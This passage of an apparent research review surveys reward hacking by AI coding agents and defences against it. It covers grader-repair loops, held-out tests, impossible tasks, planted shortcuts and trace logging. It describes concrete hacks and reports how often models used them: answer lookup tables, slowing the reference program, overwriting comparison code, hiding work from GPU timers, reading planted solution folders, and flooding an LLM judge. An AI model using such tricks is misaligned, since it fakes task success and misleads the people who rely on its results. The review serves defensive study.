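At the first gate, a model compares the grader before and after the repair and rejects changes that remove a meaningful check, hide the tests or alter what counts as completing the task. The second gate replays the known legitimate solutions, all of which must still pass. At the third, a new agent attempts the task from the instruction alone, without seeing the grader or the reference solution. If it succeeds, its solution joins the collection for later replays.

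In the date-parsing task, the attacker might read the tests and submit a parser that is just a list of the tested strings and their answers. The fixer could then have the grader generate new dates for every run. The attacker might next write a parser that calls the grader's function that computes the expected answer, and the fixer would have to run the parser where it can't reach that function.

Each gate guards against a different bad repair. A fixer could stop the first hack by banning lists in the parser, but a legitimate parser may need a list of month names, so replay would probably reject the repair. The fixer could also delete the test for "2:30 pm" because an attacker had abused it, which the patch review should catch. If the fixer cut the list of copied files down to the parser, a fresh solver that put some code in a new file would fail, which would expose the mistake.

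Letting the attacker read the grader compensates for using a fairly weak model. The team ran the loop on Terminal Bench and SETA with GPT-5.6-Luna, then tested the results with three stronger models. Zhong and colleagues give an example of how access helps from KernelBench, where the reward depends on how much faster the agent's program runs than a reference program. Attackers that could read the grader found that they could slow down the reference instead, and did so successfully twice. None of 49 attempts without access found this hack, although it doesn't strictly require seeing the code.

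### Results on Terminal Bench

The main experiment covers 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Fresh agents made three attempts per task at each stage, under four sets of instructions. One set told agents to solve the task honestly. The other three told them to attack it, using only the task description, descriptions of eight published exploits, or the grader's code. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when Claude Opus 5 was the agent.

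| State of the grader | Legitimate solves | Attacks without help | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After separation | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
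| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation provided most of the protection against published exploits, four of which came from the Berkeley team's disclosure. It hardly affected attackers that could read the code, because they could target whatever the tests failed to check. Repairs then made both kinds of attack succeed less often, but attackers that could read the code still succeeded in most attempts.

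About two thirds of the gain against unaided attacks came in the first two rounds, and the last ten rounds removed only one more percentage point (own arithmetic). Attacks with the grader's code fell by almost 10 more points over those ten rounds. A developer concerned only about agents that can't see the grader could therefore stop early.

The legitimate solve rate fell by 1.9 points from the original, or about six of 306 attempts (own arithmetic), which could be chance. This rate counts every attempt that earned the reward, with no check for hacks, so some of the fall could be false passes that the repaired grader now rejects.

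The remaining unaided hacks were concentrated in a few tasks. Opus 5 hacked 18 of the 102 tasks (17.6%) at least once in three attempts, and about two in three attempts on those 18 succeeded (own arithmetic). This suggests a low-effort extra step, which is to attack every repaired task again and leave out any that Opus 5 still hacks. With the grader's code, however, Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the tasks at least once, so applying the same rule to those attacks would discard most of the set.

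The other two test models showed the same pattern. Unaided attacks by GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 43.5% to 7.8% over the whole process, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 23.2% to 8.2%. When the models had the grader's code, their final rates were 49.3% and 40.2%, respectively.

Results on the other benchmarks depended on the type of task. On 53 KernelBench tasks, separation included moving the timing out of the submitted program's reach. Separation alone cut the success rate of unaided attacks by Opus 5 from 93.1% to 3.1%, and after repair none succeeded. On 155 SETA tasks, separation cut the rate only from 90.1% to 62.8%, and repair lowered it to 35.1%. The team examined 11 SETA tasks and found many tests that accepted fabricated reports or empty files with the right markers, which separation can't correct. The legitimate solve rate also fell more on SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from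 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini.

Opus 5 originally hacked 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without help. After repair, all three of its hacking attempts failed on 201 of those tasks.

The loop cost an estimated $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These figures cover model use but leave out some judging, review and preparation. The Terminal Bench figure is less than 1% of the $200 that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the low end of the price for having a task written (own arithmetic).

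### One repair or many

A developer could save money by collecting many hacks first and repairing the grader once. Zeng and colleagues tested this with up to 15 successful attacks per task, all against the separated version. They also ran the full loop with individual parts removed. The table again uses Opus 5 and counts single attempts.

| Version | Legitimate solves | Attacks without help | Attacks with the grader's code |
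|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| One repair, with gates | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, without gates | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Loop without separation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| Loop whose attacker can't read the grader | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Loop with a fixed list of copied files | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |

Zeng and colleagues quote the 72.5% when they discuss the single repair, but that version had no gates and rejected far more honest work. Comparing 83.3% with 63.1% is fairer. The single repair also cost $0.24 per task, about a sixth as much as the loop. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loop's advantage may come from the extra computing rather than from repeating the attacks.

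The Astropy task from the previous section gives a reason repetition itself should help. After the fixer restored the genuine tests, the attacker disabled a library function the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote its own comparison function, which the attacker overwrote, so the fixer built the comparison directly into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the tested cases, skipped tests or ended the test program early. The single repair left the vulnerable library function in place because none of the collected attacks had made the fixer remove it. Given the code, Opus 5 hacked the single-repair version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

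The Berkeley team also found that one round of repairs isn't enough. Its patches stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when Wang and colleagues searched for attacks again, the hack rate had dropped by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench remained highly vulnerable. On those four, three rounds brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%, and to zero on OSWorld and on WebArena, a benchmark of web browsing. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger benchmarks' design, which already isolated the agent from the grader. They think a patch can't make up for running both in the same process.

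Earlier work by Zhong and colleagues supports this. Their loop had no automatic separation step, and on 77 Terminal Bench tasks it reduced the success rate of attacks based on published exploits only from 50% to 39%. Without separation, the later team's loop left 82.0% of such attacks successful, compared with 5.2% for the full loop. The two studies used different models and lists of exploits, so only the general pattern is comparable.

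Zhong and colleagues also show how tasks with a common scoring system can share repairs. On KernelBench, fixers put general repairs in a common store for the other tasks to adopt. The final grader for the first task contained code written for 13 other tasks and none for its own. The success rate of unaided attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 76% to 0%, although the loop used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and fixer.

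### Keeping honest solutions valid

The easiest way for a fixer to stop hacks is to reject more work of every kind. When Zeng and colleagues removed all three gates, the legitimate solve rate fell to 71.2%, mostly in the first two rounds. Attacks also succeeded less often, at 7.5% without help and 57.5% with the code, so this version would look best if judged by attack success rate alone.

It would be a poor basis for training, because on a task that no honest attempt can pass, training can reinforce only the remaining hacks. Opus 5 failed all three honest attempts on 27 of the 102 tasks, compared with two tasks under the full loop (own arithmetic).

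| Gates in use | Legitimate solves | Attacks without help | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| No replay | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solve | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
| No patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Removing replay had the clearest effect on honest solutions, but the drop was only 3.6 points, far smaller than the drop from removing all the gates. The gates probably overlap, so each catches many of the repairs that another would have stopped.

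The evidence that the fresh solve protects honest work comes from individual cases, not from the overall figures. For example, only a fresh solve exposed the faulty repair to the image classifier task in the previous section. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved time by checking repairs only with the reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code along with the real hacks, and nobody noticed at first because the reference solution didn't load code that way. The fresh solve is worth keeping for a small set of valuable tasks.

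### What the attack success rate leaves out

The loop may label a task "robust" after three attacks in a row fail, but the label applies only to that attacker and that number of attempts. In one KernelBench task, the agent had to speed up a calculation of averages. After repairs had protected the reference answers and the reference program, the attacker returned correct results when the grader checked them, and false ones that took less computation when it measured speed. The fixer made the grader check every timed result. The attacker then computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied a new input each time.

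Three further attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. In the independent test, Opus 5 still exploited the grader by moving the work to the CPU, where the GPU timer didn't count it.

The measurements also depend on a model's classification of what counts as a hack. GPT-5.6-Sol judged all the attacks in the final tests, including its own. If it mistakes a subtle hack for a legitimate solution, the measured attack success rate will be too low. For the earlier audit, people checked the first 49 environments with a reported hack and found no false positives, but that check doesn't measure how many hacks the judge missed.

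Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 tasks because the weaker model could both solve and hack them, so the initial 69.9% isn't an estimate for Terminal Bench as a whole. The results may also be less favourable on tasks too hard for the model doing the repairs, since a fresh solver that always fails can't approve anything.

The test attackers are stronger than the model that made the repairs, which is some evidence that the repairs will hold against better models, but a future agent could be stronger still. More importantly, nobody trained an agent on the repaired tasks. The attackers were told to cheat and had three attempts each. An agent in training isn't told to cheat, but it may make thousands of attempts, and training reinforces every success. Fewer successful attacks should mean fewer opportunities to hack during training, but the experiment doesn't measure how many fewer. Zeng and colleagues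 leave that for future work.

### A hack that emerged in training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that was used while training an agent. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which an agent handles email, calendars and other apps on a simulated phone. The grader compares every action that changes something against a reference sequence. It requires an exact match for details such as the identity of an email, and uses a language model to check whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent to the reference.

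The hack appeared in search tasks, where only the final message with the answer counts. The agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex text that resembled program code. The text contained no useful information, but it overwhelmed the language model used as the grader, which accepted it. Froger and colleagues added a general check on message style, which stopped the false passes and prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments.

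They also tested the grader directly by changing a reference sequence in ways they knew would either keep it valid or break it, and confirming that the grader's verdict matched. For a task with two unrelated bookings, swapping their order should still pass, while booking for the wrong passenger should fail. Such tests need no agent, so a developer can run them after every change to the grader. As Froger and colleagues point out, these tests catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated, and the altered sequences may not resemble what agents do.

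To cover realistic behaviour, the team labelled 450 runs by hand and compared the labels with two graders' verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted runs that were successful, and recall is the share of successful runs that the grader accepted.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, given all actions and criteria | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Exact checks combined with a language model | 98% | 99% | 95% |

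Nearly half of the runs that the language model accepted on its own were failures, which is a strong argument for using exact checks wherever the task allows them. However, the 99% figure doesn't show that the grader can resist hacking. The 450 runs came from agents that worked on the benchmark without being trained against this grader. A grader can be accurate on such runs and still accept a kind of message that agents would produce only after training against it.

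An attacker told to fool the language model might have found the weakness before training, since it can try more than variations on a correct answer. But the agent developed its messages gradually, under optimisation pressure, and the attacker's three attempts may not have been enough to find them. A developer who discovers such a hack during training can add the messages to the perturbation tests, to catch any later change to the grader that would let them through again.

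## Held-out tests, held-out tasks and tasks with planted shortcuts

Even a repaired grader can have holes that nobody has found, so the developer also needs some measurements that don't feed into the reward.

| Instrument | Use on the date-parsing task | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Run the submitted parser on dates that the agent never saw and that don't affect its reward | The parser fits the tests but doesn't fix the bug |
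| Held-out tasks | Give the trained agent a bug in a library that training never used | The agent learned the training tasks but not the skill |
| Adversarial tasks | Make the tests contradict the bug report, or leave the maintainers' fix within reach and log whether the agent opens it | The agent cheats when it gets the chance |

These instruments find hacks without removing their cause. As Zeng and colleagues point out, somebody still has to repair the grader afterwards.

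### Measuring the gap

The usual measure for held-out tests is

gap = pass rate on the visible tests − pass rate on the held-out tests.

A submission's pass rate is the share of tests it passes. A parser that passes all 3 visible tests and 12 of 20 held-out tests has a gap of 40 percentage points between the two rates. To track the gap during training, a developer can compute it over many submissions, where each set's pass rate is the share of submissions that pass every test in it.

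If hidden tests determine the reward, they replace the visible tests in the formula. The agent can't read them, but training still pushes the weights towards whatever passes them, so they don't count as held out.

Suppose that 400 runs give these results (all the numbers are assumed):

| | Pass held-out tests | Fail held-out tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass visible tests | 200 | 40 | 240 |
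| Fail visible tests | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 204 | 196 | 400 |

The pass rates are 60% and 51%, so the gap is 9 points. Let b be the share of runs that pass only the visible tests (0.10), c the share that pass only the held-out tests (0.01) and n the number of runs. The standard error of the gap is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n),

which is 1.6 points here. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 6 to 12 points. Treating the two pass rates as if they came from separate sets of runs would give a standard error of 3.5 points, more than twice as large, because it ignores that most runs pass both sets or fail both.

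The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If the 400 runs are eight attempts at each of 50 tasks, and all eight always have the same result, there are effectively only 50 observations. The standard error is then 4.5 points, and the interval runs from almost 0 to 18. Adding tasks therefore narrows the interval more than adding attempts. Comparing two stages of training is harder still, because even with 400 independent runs at each stage, a rise in the gap from 9 to 12 points could easily be chance (own arithmetic throughout).

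EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed that tracks such a gap during training. It has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own deliberately exploitable grader, plus a secure grader. Running both graders on the same submission shows how much of the reward is undeserved. In one training run with a Qwen 3 model, the undeserved part grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of it came from genuine but buggy attempts that the exploitable grader accepted because its tests covered too little, rather than from intended hacks.

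### What else can open a gap

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming jobs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, but a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

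The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out results tended to be larger on bigger tasks. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps on average.

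In one clear hack, an agent asked to write a C compiler instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version from the same search was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search discarded the compiler because it selected by visible score, and training on that score would also favour the lookup table.

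Zhao and colleagues count every positive gap between visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, but their own examples don't support this. In one example, an agent built a database by writing separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. The database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, and when they classified the programs by hand, such failures were much more common than deliberate exploits.

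Their study of Claude's C Compiler is even harder to reconcile with the definition. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler under human supervision, and its development used a different set of tests, so nobody had fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. Accepting such programs is a real defect, but the gap arises because the visible tests cover features of valid programs and only the held-out set tests invalid ones.

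A similar problem affects an earlier study in the paper's appendix, in which agents sped up individual programs for graphics chips. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster on its own but didn't speed up the training of a whole model. The team labelled all of these cases as hacks, although a genuine improvement to a small part of training may also have no visible effect on overall speed.

A small gap can also mislead. Some of the C compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests, so developers should always report both pass rates alongside the gap.

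Several precautions make a gap easier to interpret:

- Hold out some tests of the same kind and difficulty as the visible ones, and report them separately from harder combinations. If the date parser handles "03/04/2026 14:30" but fails on "05/06/2026 09:15", the agent has almost certainly fitted its code to the visible strings. If it fails only on "2:30 pm", an honest oversight is just as likely.
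- Run both sets on solutions from people or agents who never saw the visible tests. These solutions can't be fitted to them, so any gap that remains estimates how much harder the held-out set is. Claude's C Compiler is an accidental control of this sort, though a different compiler might have different weaknesses.
- Check that each held-out test follows from the instruction, just as for the tests that set the reward.
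- Read a sample of the submissions that pass only the visible tests.

### Held-out tests compared with other detectors

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) read every such submission in their experiment. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem they held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, and put the rest in a folder where the agent could read and edit them. They ran three commercial coding agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

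Nine of the problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The table shows what the reviewers found in the 14 submissions that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The split between the columns was calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Verdict on the submission | 145 sound problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
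| Clear hack, such as stored answers | 2 | 5 |
| Partial method that works for many inputs | 3 | 0 |
| Honest, but too slow or missing a case | 4 | 0 |

On the sound problems, only two of the nine submissions were clear hacks, so failing a held-out test is a reason to inspect the code but doesn't prove that the agent cheated. The ambiguous problems produced five of the seven hacks, though they made up only 6% of the set. An agent has more reason to cheat when it can't pass an unreasonable test honestly, which is another reason to fix tests that don't match the instruction.

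The measured rate also depends on the denominator. On sound problems, 4.2% of all Claude Code's submissions passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Among only the submissions that passed the visible tests, the share was 8.7%. The second figure is closer to what a developer needs during training, since only submissions that pass the visible tests earn a reward.

Held-out tests also missed some bad solutions. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed them because the full pool of tests had a weakness, and splitting the pool at random left that weakness in both halves. Such a method might solve small inputs properly but return a fixed answer for large ones. Copied fixes also pass held-out tests.

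Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with two other detectors. A program that flagged edits to the test files mostly caught Gemini harmlessly deleting the test program after its correct solution had passed. A language model that read the problem and the final code did better. Used this way on the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack among the submissions from Codex and Claude Code. But the reviewers mainly checked submissions that some detector had flagged, so the count would probably leave out any hack that all the detectors missed.

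Gabor and colleagues concluded that held-out tests added little to such a judge. The tests are still useful as a first filter that takes little compute, and persuasive text in a submission can't change their results as it can a judge's verdict.

### Held-out tasks

Held-out tests check whether the agent solved a particular task. To find out whether training improved the agent's skill, the developer needs whole tasks that training never used. The next table shows how the two work together. All its numbers are assumed, including a pass rate of 40% on every measure before training.

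| What the agent learned | Training tasks, reward tests | Training tasks, held-out tests | Held-out tasks, held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general skill in fixing bugs | 70% | 67% | 60% |
| Correct fixes for the training tasks only | 70% | 67% | 41% |
| Code that fits the reward tests | 70% | 45% | 41% |

Reward alone can't distinguish an agent that fits the reward tests from one that has memorised correct fixes. Held-out tests on the training tasks detect the first, but detecting the second requires held-out tasks.

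Held-out tasks need a stronger grader than the training tasks, or at least a different one. If the two sets of tasks share a flaw in their scoring code, an agent that has learned to exploit it will score well on both, and the hack will look like a transferable skill.

Hacking can transfer to new tasks. EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. A hack rate measured only on familiar exploits can therefore miss a broader tendency to hack. The models learned from examples, not from reward, so the result doesn't show how quickly ordinary training would spread a hack.

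### Impossible tasks

On an ordinary task, someone has to judge whether a pass is honest. An impossible task doesn't require this judgment, because no honest solution can pass. For the date parser, the developer could change one test to expect 4 March from "03/04/2026 14:30" with the day-first setting on. This contradicts the bug report, so an agent that follows the report fails the test.

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified. A language model either changed one expected answer or added a test that contradicted an existing one. The team then checked that both the original fix and the unchanged code failed each altered SWE-bench task. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with a changed answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, leaving 349 of each type. They had no standard solutions for the 103 LiveCodeBench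 problems, so they couldn't check those in the same way.

The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but it passed 2.9% of the contest problems with a changed answer.

The results depend heavily on the set-up:

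- With looser instructions, GPT-5 passed up to 92% of the contest problems with contradictory tests, compared with 1% under the strict ones. On SWE-bench the same kind of change made less difference, raising its rate from 54% to 66%.
- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped agents from editing them, but some agents still wrote special cases for them.
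- Letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

An impossible task measures what an agent does when no honest solution can pass, which may differ from what it does when an honest solution is merely difficult. Passing proves that the agent broke the specification, but not that it meant to cheat. Some agents defended the contradictory behaviour as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Gabor and colleagues say that correcting a faulty test is arguably helpful, even if the instructions forbid it.

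Impossible tasks are also useful for testing judges, because the hacks are known. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models used as judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. The judge's good results in *EvilGenie* may therefore depend on the programs being short and having clear goals.

*ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* have become less informative about recent models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on both. Each model hacked 78–100% of the tasks it tried from *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2% of those from *EvilGenie*. Scores so close to the extremes make it hard to compare models or track one during training.

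### Planted shortcuts

To plant a shortcut, the developer adds a loophole to a task that can still be solved honestly. The environment records any use of the loophole, so no judge has to interpret the code afterwards. In the date task, the loophole could be a folder containing the maintainers' fix, with a program that logs every attempt to read it.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, applied this idea to 21 text games, an environment they call Hack-Verifiable TextArena. They gave agents a simulated file system and planted four kinds of shortcut:

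- a file with the solution, in 13 single-player games;
- a bug in the rules, with the source code available to read, in five of those games;
- a file with the opponent's instructions, in eight two-player games;
- a file whose contents the environment passes to the opponent, in the same eight games.

On average, the 12 models opened a solution file in 12.7% of sessions, exploited a bug in 34.8%, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and tried to influence the opponent in 3.8%. A model's rate for one shortcut was a poor guide to its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of sessions. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read the opponent's instructions in 60%. A developer who plants only one kind of shortcut could easily misjudge a model.

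*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the same method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. Each environment contains an "admin" folder with the reference solution and the tests, and the system logs access to them. The table gives the share of runs with logged access under three sets of instructions. The 95% intervals, in brackets, were calculated for this report.

| Model | No warning | General warning against shortcuts | Told not to read the folder |
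|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 23% (15–33%) | 12% (7–20%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% (22–41%) | 17% (11–27%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34% (25–45%) | 16% (10–25%) | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% (35–55%) | 25% (17–35%) | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% (37–58%) | 60% (49–69%) | 16% |

The intervals for the first three models overlap so much that their order is only weak evidence of a real difference. Gemini's increase after the general warning could also be due to chance. Even a model with no hacks in 88 runs could have a true hack rate of about 3%, which would produce hundreds of hacks over tens of thousands of training runs.

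The general warning is the most realistic condition, since a developer can't forbid a loophole that nobody knows about. It roughly halved the hacking rate for four of the five models, but a substantial number of hacks remained.

Logging can prove that an agent accessed the files, but not what it intended. According to the paper, the folder carries a notice against exploring it, but the notice as printed only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user and offered to redo the work without them. This counts as a hack in the log, and the agent did gain an unfair advantage, but a developer may want to distinguish it from cases where an agent hides what it did.

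Roth and colleagues admit that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. They still argue that many hacks are deliberate, because some traces contain explicit plans to cheat and because models that had hacked once in a series of games almost always did so again. The repetition could also mean that the agent had learned that the file was there. Logging whether the file's answer later appears in the submission would show whether the agent used the file or only opened it, though it wouldn't settle whether the agent meant to cheat.

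*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead uses shortcuts that arise from ordinary set-ups, such as a grader's index file left beside the data. Its tasks cover processing data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing records from several files. One program recomputes the correct result outside the agent's sandbox, and a separate set of rules checks the run's logs for hacks. A run can therefore count as both correct and a hack, for instance when an agent copies the right answer from the index file.

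Hack rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. All 13 rates rose on harder versions of the tasks, which had the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The increase for Sonnet alone could be chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking in harder games. Developers should therefore plant shortcuts in tasks at least as hard as those used in training.

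Thaman checked the rules by reading 50 runs they had flagged and 50 they hadn't. Three of the flagged runs were doubtful, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. With a sample of only 50, though, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain hacks. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average, so the real hack rate could be almost twice that (own arithmetic).

### What a planted shortcut can't show

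The log records only the use of planted shortcuts, so it misses an agent that leaves the "admin" folder alone but writes an empty report with the right headings. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* therefore describes its rates as lower bounds on hacking in general. Planting several kinds of shortcut helps, as does attacking the grader, which may reveal loopholes worth imitating. The method also needs an environment with few unplanned loopholes, because agents may use those instead.

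An agent may also recognise a planted shortcut as a trap and behave well only there. Shortcuts modelled on accidental leaks, such as an answer in a configuration file or a newer version of the library among the installed packages, should be harder to recognise than a folder that contains the full solution to every task. A low rate of shortcut use would still be weak evidence that an agent behaves well elsewhere if it can tell when it is being tested.

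Planted shortcuts can at least give an early warning of reward hacking if they are used repeatedly during training. EleutherAI proposes adding easily hacked "canary" problems to an evaluation set for this purpose, but hasn't reported a test of the idea. If an agent takes a shortcut in 1% of runs, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* cost roughly $1.10 per run, so each check would cost about $340. The longer tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cost $5–50 each, so the same check would cost $1,500–15,000 (own arithmetic).

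### How held-out sets wear out

A held-out set loses value each time a developer uses it to make a decision. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of an agent during training, all with a true pass rate of 60%, and tests each on 200 held-out tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 66.5% on average, so a developer who keeps that version and reports its score will overstate its ability by about 6.5 points (own arithmetic). In practice the versions attempt the same tasks and make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of comparisons.

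Reading the individual failures leaks more information from the held-out tests into training. If the date parser fails a held-out test on time zones and the developer adds training tasks about time zones, the next score will overstate progress on everything else. The agent can also learn directly from a held-out test if it can submit several times and see whether each attempt passes.

Moving a test into the reward ends its use as a held-out test, but it may still be worth doing because the reward becomes harder to earn by accident. Zhao and colleagues tried something close to this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set while keeping the held-out set fixed. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The agents' weights didn't change in this experiment, so it is weak evidence about training.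 It is also unclear how much the database really improved, because the new visible tests were of the same type as the held-out ones. To find out, the developer would need another set of tests that combined the features in other ways.

None of these benchmark papers gives a schedule for replacing held-out sets. The following rules come from the mechanisms above, and the numbers in them are assumptions that a developer should adjust:

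1. Split tasks by source. Put all tasks from one repository, author or template on the same side, along with any copies of the repository. Two bugs in the same date library have too much in common for one to be a fair test of training on the other.
2. Split tests by type as well as at random. The random part detects code fitted to particular cases, and the other part can reveal weaknesses that a random split would copy into both sets.
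3. Keep a working set for routine decisions and a sealed set for rare ones, such as whether to release a model. If scores on the working set rise well above those on the sealed set, and the difference exceeds the sampling error, the working set is worn out.
4. Record every use, including who saw individual failures. A limit of ten decisions per set would be a reasonable start.
5. Retire a test or task as soon as it enters the reward, the training data or a public web page. Retire a whole set when nearly every run passes it, because it can no longer show improvement.
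6. Prepare replacements in advance. At the $200–2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted, 100 new tasks would cost $20,000–200,000 (own arithmetic). Retired tasks can go into training, which recovers part of the cost.

Planted shortcuts also become less effective over time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* made all 89 environments and the agents' traces public for other researchers to use. Future models may train on them and learn what the "admin" folder is for, so a developer who adopts the method should at least change the folder's name, location and contents.

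## Inspecting the trace of what the agent did

Two agents could submit the same repair to the date parser. One might have found the line that drops the day-first setting, while the other might have copied the maintainers' fix from a newer release of the library. Both repairs pass the reward tests and would pass any held-out test, and a reviewer would see identical code. Only the trace shows which agent did the debugging. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studies agents that carry out machine-learning research, makes the general point that the reward alone can't show whether a run is a hack, because that depends on how the run obtained the reward.

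A trace can't expose every leak. An agent that remembers the fix from its earlier training doesn't need to look it up, so its run may look like quick debugging.

### What to record

The Qwen Team's monitor, described below, uses a log of the agent's commands, network accesses, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final change. The last two rows of the table add two more records, and the table gives an example of what each record could reveal on the date task.

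| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Commands and their outputs | The agent printed the parser from a newer release |
| Files opened | It read a reference solution left in the environment |
| Files edited, with each version | It changed a test and restored it before submitting |
| Network requests, including blocked ones | It tried to download the maintainers' fix |
| Version-control operations | It searched the history for the bug's number |
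| Final change | The parser has special cases for the three visible strings |
| Messages and recorded reasoning | It planned to copy the fix, or explained why it needed the history |
| Grader's code, settings and output | An attempt to tamper with the tests did or didn't affect the reward |

The last row matters because the agent's side of the record can be hard to interpret. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, the trace and the result for hacked and honest runs from 26 tasks. The model labelled only 36.4% of the runs correctly. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. The final labels in *BenchShield* also drew on the grader's source code, which shows what could influence the score, and on the record of the outcome, which shows whether an attempt reached the reward. The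 environment's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed. This was a small test, and other studies got much better results from traces alone, but these extra records take little effort to keep.

The log should be out of the agent's reach. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, kept it on the host machine and replayed the recorded actions in a fresh simulator, which had to reproduce every result. Replay is a good test of whether a log is complete, though it only works if the environment behaves the same way each time. Logging file and network access at the operating-system level also helps, because an agent can put several actions into one script, and the command history then shows only that the script ran.

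### Fixed rules and model monitors

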